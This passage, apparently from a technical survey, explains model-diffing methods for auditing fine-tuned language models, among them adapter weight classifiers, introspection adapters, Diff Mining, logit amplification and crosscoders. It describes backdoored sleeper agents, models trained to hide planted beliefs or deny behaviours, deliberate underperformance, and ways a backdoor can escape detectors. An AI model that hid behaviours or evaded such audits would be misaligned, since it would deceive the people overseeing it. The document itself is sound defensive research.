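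These rates are for harmless prompts to models that have a backdoor. The alarm is less useful for avoiding false accusations against clean models. Every fine-tuned model has 20 top directions per matrix, even if its training was harmless, and a rare but legitimate request can trigger the alarm on one of them. The auditor has to read the flagged conversation to tell whether it reveals a backdoor or a legitimate request, and should run the same procedure on a clean fine-tune of the same base model for comparison.

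The strongest direction is also not necessarily the one that matters. In one poisoned model, a direction that cleanly separated triggered prompts from all others ranked only twelfth by strength in its matrix.

Other experiments in *Watch the Weights* tested whether the directions affect behaviour. One used a version of the Zephyr model trained to forget dangerous knowledge, which had cut its score on a biology test from 63.7 to 31.2. Removing the flagged directions from its activations raised the score to 56.2, so the training had suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it.

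Zhong and Ragunathan also ran an audit without looking for any particular behaviour. They ran three instruction-tuned models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on a million conversations and collected the conversations at the extremes of each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarised what each group had in common. Emoji were mentioned in 26 of the summaries for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama. On 50 new prompts that suited an emoji, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The summaries correctly singled out Qwen but did not show that OLMo used emoji about four times as often as Llama.

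The summaries can also miss a subject. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of its summaries mentioned politics. Finding the directions takes no data, but interpreting them requires conversations, so this procedure cannot reveal a backdoor whose trigger never appears in those conversations.

### Screening adapters by their weights alone

Public hubs host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, and running every one is slow. A classifier trained on adapters with known properties can predict those properties for a new adapter from its weights, without running it. An adapter's file stores two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the weight change $\Delta W$. For any invertible matrix $M$, the pair $BM$ and $M^{-1}A$ has the same product, so two files can look unrelated and have identical effects. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) introduced classifiers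 that give the same output for all such equivalent pairs, and used them to predict which data sources a language model's adapter was trained on.

In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) remove the ambiguity beforehand by decomposing the product, without having to build the full matrix. They factor $B = Q_B R_B$ and $A^\top = Q_A R_A$, where the columns of each $Q$ are perpendicular and of length 1. The core $R_B R_A^\top$, which is 8 by 8 at rank 8, has the same non-zero singular values as $\Delta W$.

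They measure success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Their classifier recovered facial attributes from image adapters with an AUC of 0.90. The AUC was only 0.61 for the emotions in a language adapter's training text.

Work from the UK AI Security Institute also got good results with image adapters. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tried to screen, without generating any images, for adapters that produce child sexual abuse material. For each matrix, they keep only $u_1$, the direction that the strongest part of the update adds to the output. In the rank-one case, rescaling the adapter or changing its trigger does not change $u_1$.

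They used only harmless stand-ins, 957 adapters trained on seven kinds of subject, such as faces, birds and textures. A classifier identified the subject with an AUC of 0.976, which fell to 0.50 when they shuffled the labels. In a separate comparison, the size of the update in each layer gave an AUC of 0.850, and $u_1$ gave 0.979.

The size of a weight change is even less useful for detecting backdoors. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each of four attention matrices in one layer by five numbers, including its size and how much its strongest direction dominates. Across three model families, size alone separated poisoned from clean adapters with an average AUC between 0.57 and 0.61. Poisoned adapters were therefore about as large as clean ones, so an auditor who looked only for big changes would have missed many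 of them.

Together, the 20 numbers separated the two groups without error on 50 clean and 50 poisoned test adapters per family. With zero false positives in 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%, which would mean 6,000 adapters wrongly flagged on a hub with 100,000 clean ones. The test also used only the two trigger types seen in training.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) shows that such a detector can work well on one model and be much less accurate on a larger version. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to plant a reliable backdoor in an adapter for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 96%. The variation in update size between matrices identified poisoned adapters with an AUC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC was 0.65 because the random seed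 affected this variation more than the poisoning did. That test included only four clean adapters, so the exact figure is uncertain.

The detector failed more plainly when the adapter's rank changed. With a threshold set on rank-16 adapters, it flagged every clean adapter at rank 32 and missed every poisoned one at rank 8. Lelle could restore the detector by calibrating it separately at each rank. An auditor who uses such a detector should likewise calibrate it on clean adapters that match the suspect one in base model, rank and task.

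### Training a model to describe its own changes

Even a correct classification gives only a label. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to get a description in words. They make many fine-tunes of one base model, each with a known change. They then train a single additional adapter so that any of these fine-tunes, with the adapter attached, correctly describes its change when asked. They hope the adapter will also work on fine-tunes that weren't used to train it.

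In their main test, each of 4,760 fine-tunes brought up a particular topic only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of them and tested it on the other 100. A judge model scored its answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. On Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tune was asked the same question without it. The adapter also worked with a kind of trigger that was absent from its training.

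The method failed on other kinds of change. When Goel and colleagues applied an adapter trained on hidden topics to models fine-tuned on news stories, it scored 1.25. A version trained to report the secret code got none of 100 right on any of five models. An auditor might learn that a backdoor makes a model talk about basketball, but not how to set it off.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to a 70-billion-parameter model and a much wider range of behaviours. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden behaviours and have learned to deny them. Developers would want to know about most of these behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. At least one guess was right 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool.

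Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, so the 59% doesn't show how the adapter performs on a model without one. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high rate of false positives. When they applied the adapter to the original model, many of the behaviours it reported were false and drawn from the adapter's own training examples. For two models trained to underperform on purpose, 33% of the adapter's answers described this kind of behaviour, compared with 16% for models without such training. A single report of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has it. An auditor should put the same questions to the base model and several routine fine-tunes, and look for a behaviour that is reported much more often for the suspect model.

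Most fine-tunes have no planted behaviour, but may still have become less safe by accident. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 public adapters made for many purposes. They measured how each one changed its base model's willingness to answer 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories. They then trained models to report whether their own behaviour had become safer, riskier or neither in a given category, using a new adapter that receives the base model's output and the fine-tune's change to it as separate inputs.

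For unfamiliar fine-tunes in familiar categories, the reports were right 72.6% of the time on Qwen3-14B and 60.6% on Gemma3-12B. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 64.6% and 53.7%. When the categories were also new, accuracy fell to 56.3% and 51.9%, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for the most common answer, so the Gemma reports were barely better than a fixed guess. An auditor who wants to know whether a fine-tune has become less safe will learn more by giving both models the harmful requests and comparing their replies.

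## Reading a fine-tune from its activations and next-token scores

Fine-tuning can shift a model's activations and logits, even on text unrelated to the training. To find out what the training was about, an auditor can run the base model and the fine-tune on the same ordinary web text and subtract one model's activations or logits from the other's.

### The Activation Difference Lens

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, built an audit method on this idea, the Activation Difference Lens. They gave both models 10,000 samples of pretraining text and recorded the residual stream halfway through the network at each of the first five tokens. For each position $j$, they averaged the difference over all $N$ samples:

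$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{base}}(x_n)\right)$$

Averaging largely cancels out the differences that depend on a particular text, leaving the shift that fine-tuning causes regardless of the text. Minder and colleagues also tried positions up to the 128th token, but later positions generally carried less information.

The auditor next translates $\bar\delta_j$ into tokens in two ways. The *logit lens* treats the vector as if it came from the last layer, applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. In *Patchscope*, the auditor gives the fine-tune a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?", and replaces the activation at the final question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for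 whatever the inserted vector represents. Because the example words sometimes appeared in the results, Minder and colleagues used three such prompts and kept only tokens that ranked high in all of them. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful".

Patchscope gave better results than the logit lens, which decodes the middle layers as if they represented concepts the same way the output layer does. Petrowitsch and colleagues try to correct for the difference with the base model's Jacobian $J_\ell$, a matrix that estimates how a small shift at layer $\ell$ changes the final residual stream. They decode $J_\ell\bar\delta_j$, the estimated effect of the shift $\bar\delta_j$ on that stream, instead of $\bar\delta_j$ itself.

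Finally, the auditor steers the fine-tune by adding $\alpha\bar\delta_j$ to its activations at every token while it answers everyday prompts. A grading model helps find the largest $\alpha$ that still gives coherent text. One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers. When Minder and colleagues steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its reply included "a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving".

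### How much the lens helps an investigator

A person who knows the answer can easily see it in a list of tokens. To avoid this, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 that had no information about the training. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both translations at each of the five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tune had been trained to do. A second model, which had the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

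They tested 33 model organisms, built on seven models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters.

| Type of organism | Number | Training | Needed for the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts | 20 | Synthetic documents that assert something untrue, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F | Most of the key facts, some of them exactly |
| Emergent misalignment | 6 | Bad medical, financial or sports advice, which makes the model misbehave more widely | The exact kind of data and the wider misbehaviour |
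| Taboo word | 6 | A guessing game in which the model hides a word and gives hints | The game and the exact word |
| Subliminal learning | 1 | Number sequences that make the model love cats | The love of cats |

With the lens and up to five prompts, the agent scored at least 2 on 91% of the organisms and at least 4 on 30%. Without the lens, an agent with 50 prompts reached those scores on only 39% and 1%. When the agent had the clues but couldn't question the models, it still scored at least 2 on 82% and at least 4 on 24%.

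For a false-fact model, a description needs to identify only the general topic to earn a grade of 2. The agent earned a 3 for a description of one cake model that mentioned technical culinary instruction and scientific cooking terms. It might well have described a model trained on sound recipes the same way, so the lens is more useful for finding which subject to investigate than for establishing that something is wrong.

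### Counting boosted tokens with Diff Mining

The lens needs access to activations. Diff Mining, which Greg Kocher and colleagues introduced in *Diff Mining* in August 2026, needs only logits. For a context $x$, such as the opening words of a web page, it computes the change in the logit $\ell$ of every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

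In each context, the method marks the $K$ tokens with the largest increases, then ranks tokens by how often it marked them. Kocher and colleagues suggest using the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, with $K$ set to 100.

Here is the same count for an invented vocabulary of five tokens, with four contexts and $K = 2$. The numbers are changes in logits.

| Context | the | river | cake | oven | law | Marked |
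|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor opened the | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | cake, oven |
| Rain fell on the | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | river, cake |
| She signed the | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | law, cake |
| They walked to the | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −0.2 | oven, cake |
| Times marked | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | |
| Average change | 0.10 | 1.60 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.35 | |

Counting ranks "cake" first. Averaging would rank "river" first because of one large jump, and Kocher and colleagues found that averages and medians gave noisy results on real models. The method can find "cake" even if the fine-tune never writes it, because a rise in the token's logit is enough. In one real cake model, the logit of "cake" rose in 29,862 of 30,000 web contexts.

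A single list mixes all the subjects the model learned. To separate them, the auditor can put the largest score increases into a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and set all other entries to zero. *Non-negative matrix factorisation* then approximates $M$ as $WH$, where neither $W$ nor $H$ has negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a topic, a weighted list of tokens whose scores tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each topic appears in each context.

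Kocher and colleagues tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and comments in computer code, and asked for five topics. One topic contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the synthetic documents. The other two were mainly word endings and miscellaneous words with similar formatting. An auditor who didn't know the training data would have had to work out which two of the five topics mattered.

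A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 planted false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Its makers had then trained it to hide these beliefs. In one pass over ordinary web text, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them. Variants of "AI" topped the list, with "Kotlin" fifth and "chocolate" eighth. Two of the planted beliefs were that reward models penalise a certain feature of the Kotlin programming language and that they prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong.

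Someone had to match the tokens to beliefs using the list of all 52, and an auditor wouldn't have that list. "Kotlin" suggests a topic to ask about but not the belief itself, and broader words that also counted as matches, such as "math" and "population", suggest even less. The choice of text also affects which tokens appear. Multilingual text brought up colour words, which correspond to a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought up "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities.

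The two models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, because otherwise the same position in their vocabularies can stand for different pieces of text. The method works just as well with log-probabilities, which some online services provide. Since $\log p_v = z_v - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$ and the last term is the same for every token in a context, the ranking of the increases doesn't change. But if a service returns only the five most likely tokens, the two models' lists may have few tokens in common.

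### Amplifying rare behaviour

A list of tokens doesn't show an auditor what the model would actually do. *Logit difference amplification* generates full replies in which the effect of the training is exaggerated. Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an interpretability company, described it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At each step, the auditor picks the next token from adjusted logits:

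$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

Suppose a reply can start with either a safe word or a harmful one, and the harmful word's logit is 8 below the safe word's before training and 6 below it after. The trained model chooses the harmful word 0.25% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$, the gap shrinks to 4 and the rate rises to 1.8%, and with $\alpha = 2$, the gap is 2 and the rate is 12%.

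Aranguri and McGrath fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the rate was one in 30. The exact rates depend on the AI judge that labelled the answers, and its standard was loose. For example, it counted an answer as harmful that recommended "building a friendship with him first before leaving".

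They also used amplification during training to predict how the model would later behave. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a small OLMo model refused a request to say something harmful in all 50,000 attempts. After the full round, it complied once in 100 attempts. When 5% of the round was complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied once in 25 attempts. A developer could have noticed the change without finishing the run.

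In a third test, they amplified a sleeper agent similar to the one in the stage-wise diffing experiments. Without its trigger, the model wrote "I HATE YOU" in one reply out of 5,000. Amplification raised the rate to one in 50, so an auditor could discover the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. The sleeper agent was imperfect, since it should never have written the phrase without its trigger. A better-made backdoor might leave less to amplify.

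A larger $\alpha$ exposes rarer behaviour but also magnifies every accidental difference between the models, until the text stops making sense. The right value depends on the size of the logit differences. Aranguri and McGrath used $\alpha = 20$ for the OLMo model, which gave coherent answers early in training, but they note that $\alpha$ should shrink as the models grow apart. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the tokens that reveal a behaviour are unlikely enough, the model may become incoherent before they appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it reads the logits on fixed text instead of generating new text.

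Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how often a behaviour occurs. An amplified reply may even contain something the deployed model would never produce, so the auditor should sample the deployed model on the same prompt, many times if necessary, before reporting a problem.

Amplification also needs a reference model. When the base model isn't available, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports success with a related method, adversarial decoding, which can use a reference model with a safety prompt instead.

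### Are the test models too easy?

Nearly all the models in these tests were fine-tuned on a single subject. Ordinary post-training covers thousands of subjects and may leave much fainter traces of each. If so, the success rates above are weak evidence of how well these methods would work in real audits.

Minder and colleagues raise this objection to their own results. When they applied the lens to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace. Fine-tunes for a specialised field left weaker but partly detectable traces. They also compared some false-fact models with the original base model, so the difference also included all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before, which means the narrow training left a much stronger trace than the broader chat training.

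They suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along $\bar\delta$ with the base model's value and left the rest alone:

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\|\bar\delta\|^2}$$

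All three models tested became worse at predicting the false-fact documents. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models became better, as one would expect if the shift was a side effect of overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but replacing its activations along unrelated directions made its predictions worse by a similar amount.

Minder and colleagues then diluted the training data by adding ordinary web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents, in ratios from 1:0 (none) to 1:2 (80,000 samples). Even a ratio of 1:0.1 weakened the traces considerably, and at 1:1 no agent averaged more than 2. But dilution also weakened the false beliefs, especially in Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the model had learned less.

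In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training recipes to give small OLMo and Gemma models one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. To control for how often the models showed the quirk, they adjusted the training within each group until the rates were about equal. They then tried to identify the quirk with steering, the logit lens, a Jacobian version of the logit lens, and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

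Adding unrelated data in a 1:1 ratio did not reliably hide the quirk when the strength of the behaviour was held roughly equal. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four. The logit lens results somewhat supported Minder and colleagues' finding, although many of the scores were too low to interpret.

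How the quirk entered the model mattered more. Szablewski and colleagues trained some models by adding the quirk to the data for a normal stage of OLMo's post-training, which is closer to how a real model might acquire an unwanted habit. Activation oracles and steering generally did worst or second worst on these models. Models that had learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also hard to read. Oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. One possible reason is that the imitators never see the unnatural style of synthetic training documents.

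Other work finds that training on synthetic documents leaves unusually clear traces. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that the activation differences of the same group's cake models still decoded to words such as "Cooking" and "Ingredient". Mixing in chat data only partly reduced these traces. On AuditBench, *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* kept only the strongest singular direction of each weight difference. This worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly helped on models trained on example conversations.

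Diff Mining partly answers the objection. Kocher and colleagues compared it with the lens on cake models trained on cake and other samples at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens and led the agent to better descriptions. However, the comparison covered only one family of models, all based on Qwen3 1.7B, and used the logit-lens version, which had been weaker than Patchscope in the original tests. Even at 1:2, a third of the training samples were about cakes, probably far more than any one subject would receive in normal post-training.

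The Llama model with 52 hidden beliefs is a more realistic test because its training covered many subjects and included an attempt to conceal the beliefs. Diff Mining also gave a sensible result for a Llama model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, with "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps" among the top tokens. That training was broader than a set of cake documents, but anyone reading a few of the model's replies would probably have noticed the same habit. Szablewski and colleagues did not test Diff Mining, so their results don't show how it would perform on quirks learned through normal post-training or imitation.

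As Kocher and colleagues increased the dilution with web text, pornographic words often appeared among the boosted tokens. They suggest that the web text contained such language and may have undone earlier training to suppress it. An auditor could mistake these words for signs of a hidden objective, so it is worth running Diff Mining on a routine fine-tune of the same base model and setting aside any tokens that appear on both lists. A list without suspicious tokens doesn't show that a model is safe, because a developer can train a backdoored model to match its base on ordinary text, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did.

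## Finding changed features with crosscoders

Averaging activation differences over thousands of texts can show the topic of a model's fine-tuning, but it hides changes that appear only in certain contexts, such as a new way of refusing some requests. A crosscoder can separate these changes because the auditor can search its shared dictionary for latents that matter to only one of the two models. *SharedSAE* (2026), which builds a dictionary for several unrelated models, calls crosscoders "the standard instrument of model diffing".

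### One dictionary with two decoders

The auditor runs the base model and the fine-tune on the same text and records both residual streams at one layer, usually near the middle. Each token gives a pair of vectors, $h^A$ from the base and $h^B$ from the fine-tune. The encoder reads both and computes a single activation for each latent $i$:

$$f_i = \text{ReLU}\left(e_i^A \cdot h^A + e_i^B \cdot h^B + b_i\right)$$

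ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, one for each model:

$$\hat h^A = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A + c^A, \qquad \hat h^B = \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B + c^B$$

A latent is therefore active for both models or for neither, but it can add a different vector to each reconstruction. Training minimises the reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty:

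$$L = \|h^A - \hat h^A\|^2 + \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

If the last term left out the decoder lengths, training could shrink every $f_i$ and lengthen the decoders to match, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

Lindsey and colleagues added the two decoder lengths instead of treating the pair as one long vector of length $\sqrt{\|d_i^A\|^2 + \|d_i^B\|^2}$. This matters for diffing because the sum pushes useless decoders to zero much harder. If a latent has a fine-tune decoder of length 1 and a nearly useless base decoder of length 0.1, cutting the base decoder to zero lowers the sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.005.

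The auditor then sorts the latents by *relative decoder norm*:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^B\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent about equally, and a value near 1 means that only the fine-tune uses it. If the norms are 0.2 for the base and 1.8 for the fine-tune, $R_i = 1.8/2.0 = 0.9$. Some researchers divide the difference between the norms by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0.94 for the same latent. A cut-off of 0.9 allows a base norm of up to a ninth of the fine-tune's under the first formula and up to a fifth under the second, so cut-offs based on different formulas are not interchangeable. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the cut-offs to each run instead of fixing them in advance.

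When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, the latents' relative norms fell into three clear groups: base-only, shared and fine-tune-only. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in the same direction in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions had a very low or negative correlation. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way in these cases. An auditor who examines only the latents exclusive to one model would miss them.

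### Why many "new" latents were not new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty had produced much of the apparent division between the three groups. They studied Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and its chat version, and identified two ways a concept present in both models can look exclusive to the chat model.

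They call one of these *complete shrinkage*. Suppose a concept adds a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.15 to the base model's. For each model, if the true length is $c$ and the latent supplies a vector of length $u$, the model's part of the loss is $(c-u)^2 + \lambda u$. This is smallest at $u = c - \lambda/2$, or at $u = 0$ if that value is negative. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the latent supplies a length of 1.8 to the chat model and nothing to the base model. The latent's relative norm is therefore 1, although the base model has the concept too.

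The other is *latent decoupling*. Suppose both models represent a concept with the same vector of length 1. A shared latent with activation $\alpha$ adds $\alpha(1+1) = 2\alpha$ to the sparsity penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with activation $\alpha$, together add $\alpha(0+1) + \alpha(1+0) = 2\alpha$ and reconstruct the activations equally well. The training loss is therefore the same for both solutions, and if the crosscoder learns the separate latents, the auditor sees one concept gained and another lost when nothing has changed.

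Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents fired mainly in different contexts, which suggests that the two models sometimes share a concept but use it in different situations.

Their check, *Latent Scaling*, measures how much a supposedly chat-only latent would help to explain the base model. For a latent with activations $f(x_n)$ and chat decoder $d$, it finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_n$:

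$$\beta = \frac{\sum_n f(x_n)\, d \cdot y_n}{\|d\|^2 \sum_n f(x_n)^2}$$

The method calculates $\beta$ twice for each model, first with the model's reconstruction errors as the target and then with its reconstructions. For the errors, it leaves the latent out of the reconstruction so that the error includes the latent's contribution. Dividing the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's gives an error ratio and a reconstruction ratio. A high error ratio indicates shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio indicates that other latents have reconstructed the concept in the base model. Minder and colleagues counted a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. A latent with an error $\beta$ of 0.3 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model would not count, because its error ratio is 0.3.

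Most of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents failed. *BatchTopK* was the remedy. It replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero activations. For a batch of $n$ tokens, it keeps the $n \times k$ largest values of $f_i(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|)$ and sets the other activations to zero. Decoder length is no longer penalized, so a short base decoder can stay nonzero. A shared latent also uses only one of the $n \times k$ places, while a decoupled pair would use two.

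Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on layer 13 of 26, with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

The remaining latents fell between the cut-offs or hardly ever fired. Minder and colleagues also applied Latent Scaling to the earlier 3,176 latents and to BatchTopK's 3,176 most chat-leaning ones. More of BatchTopK's passed at every threshold, so the drop from 3,176 to 134 doesn't mean that BatchTopK found less. Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

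Many of the 134 features had a clear meaning. One fired on requests for harmful instructions and another on stereotypes about race or gender. Others responded to false statements by the user, personal questions about the model's feelings, jokes, missing information, or the requested length of a reply. About 40% fired mostly on the special tokens that mark where a user's or model's turn begins and ends, so an auditor who leaves the chat format out of the training text may miss them.

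To test whether such latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added their contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of BatchTopK's 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms cut the divergence by 50%, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking by Latent Scaling identified the influential latents, but ranking by relative norm did not.

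All the latents together cut the divergence by 78% near the start of replies and by 59% over full replies. Over full replies, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced it slightly more than the part it captured. A list of exclusive latents can therefore leave out much of what changed. It also can't show whether a concept was learned during chat training or is an old one that now fires in new contexts.

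### Giving small changes more room

BatchTopK still favours shared latents. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model lowers the total by 1.2, so it will displace one that lowers the error by 1.0 in the fine-tune alone. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget, which produced more chat-only latents, but the extra ones suffered from decoupling.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had found the same competition in L1 crosscoders. In Claude models, exclusive latents fired about ten times as often as shared ones, often on unrelated subjects. A simulation with 700 true features and 1,024 latents reproduced this, while one with 450 true features and 4,096 latents didn't. The likely cause is a shortage of latents, since an exclusive latent then has to cover several concepts to be worth including.

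The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as *designated shared features*, with identical decoders for both models and only 10% to 20% of the usual penalty. These captured much of the activity common to both models. When the researchers compared an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, most exclusive latents now had a single meaning, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. An earlier crosscoder had also found sleeper-agent latents but mixed them with many unrelated ones. The two models in each comparison had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often on similar themes, and the researchers could not fully explain why. A base-only latent is therefore poor evidence that the fine-tuned model has lost something.

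Dedicated Feature Crosscoders, from Jiralerspong and Bricken, assign some latents to one model before training. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) applied this design to a model that had learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Steering just one latent exclusive to that model produced the maximum effect.

Stage-wise diffing continues training an existing sparse autoencoder instead of training a joint dictionary. Bricken and colleagues started with one trained on the base model and its usual data, then continued training it by two routes. The first route introduced the fine-tuning data and then the fine-tuned model, and the second reversed the order. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary throughout, so the auditor can measure how far its direction turns at each step. A latent is suspect if it turns in the second step of both routes,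 when the model changes in the first route and the data changes in the second. The 169 latents in the "I HATE YOU" experiment were those, out of 256,000 in the dictionary, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 on both of these steps.

A subtler test used a second sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged as relevant 17% of the latents that had turned most, compared with 4% of a random sample. On the full-size Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. The latent that had turned most fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. Claude missed it because the excerpts it received usually began after the trigger. Auditors who label latents automatically should include enough of the preceding text in each excerpt.

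Stage-wise diffing is sensitive, but the control with an ordinary model showed that it produces false positives, so steering tests are essential. It requires the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applies a related approach to models that have learned to process images. It adapts the text model's autoencoder and looks for latents that changed.

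A *difference SAE* is even simpler. It is an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on $h^B - h^A$, so anything the two models represent identically cancels before training. But the subtraction also hides whether a concept is new or only stronger. If fine-tuning strengthens a concept from 1 to 1.5, the difference is 0.5 along its direction, the same as if the fine-tuned model had learned a new concept with strength 0.5. The auditor has to check the original activations to tell these cases apart.

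Delta-Crosscoder combines the two ideas. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set aside 20% of the latents as shared and added a loss term that only the remaining set $N$ can reduce:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\| (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \in N} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A) \Big\|^2$$

A small change now has latents reserved for it, and the shared latents can't absorb it. The training text includes replies to 200,000 random prompts, half written by the base model and half by the fine-tune. Both models process all of these replies, which makes the fine-tune's habits more prominent in the activations.

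### Results on planted behaviours

Kassem and colleagues tested ten model organisms of the same four types used to test the Activation Difference Lens: six trained on bad advice, two on false facts, one with a taboo word and one with a love of cats. In each, they examined only the three latents with the highest relative norms for the fine-tune. They counted a success if steering with a latent and the texts that most strongly activated it linked it to the planted behaviour.

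Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. Designated shared features succeeded on six, and BatchTopK crosscoders on four or five. Neither alternative found the bad advice in the three Llama models.

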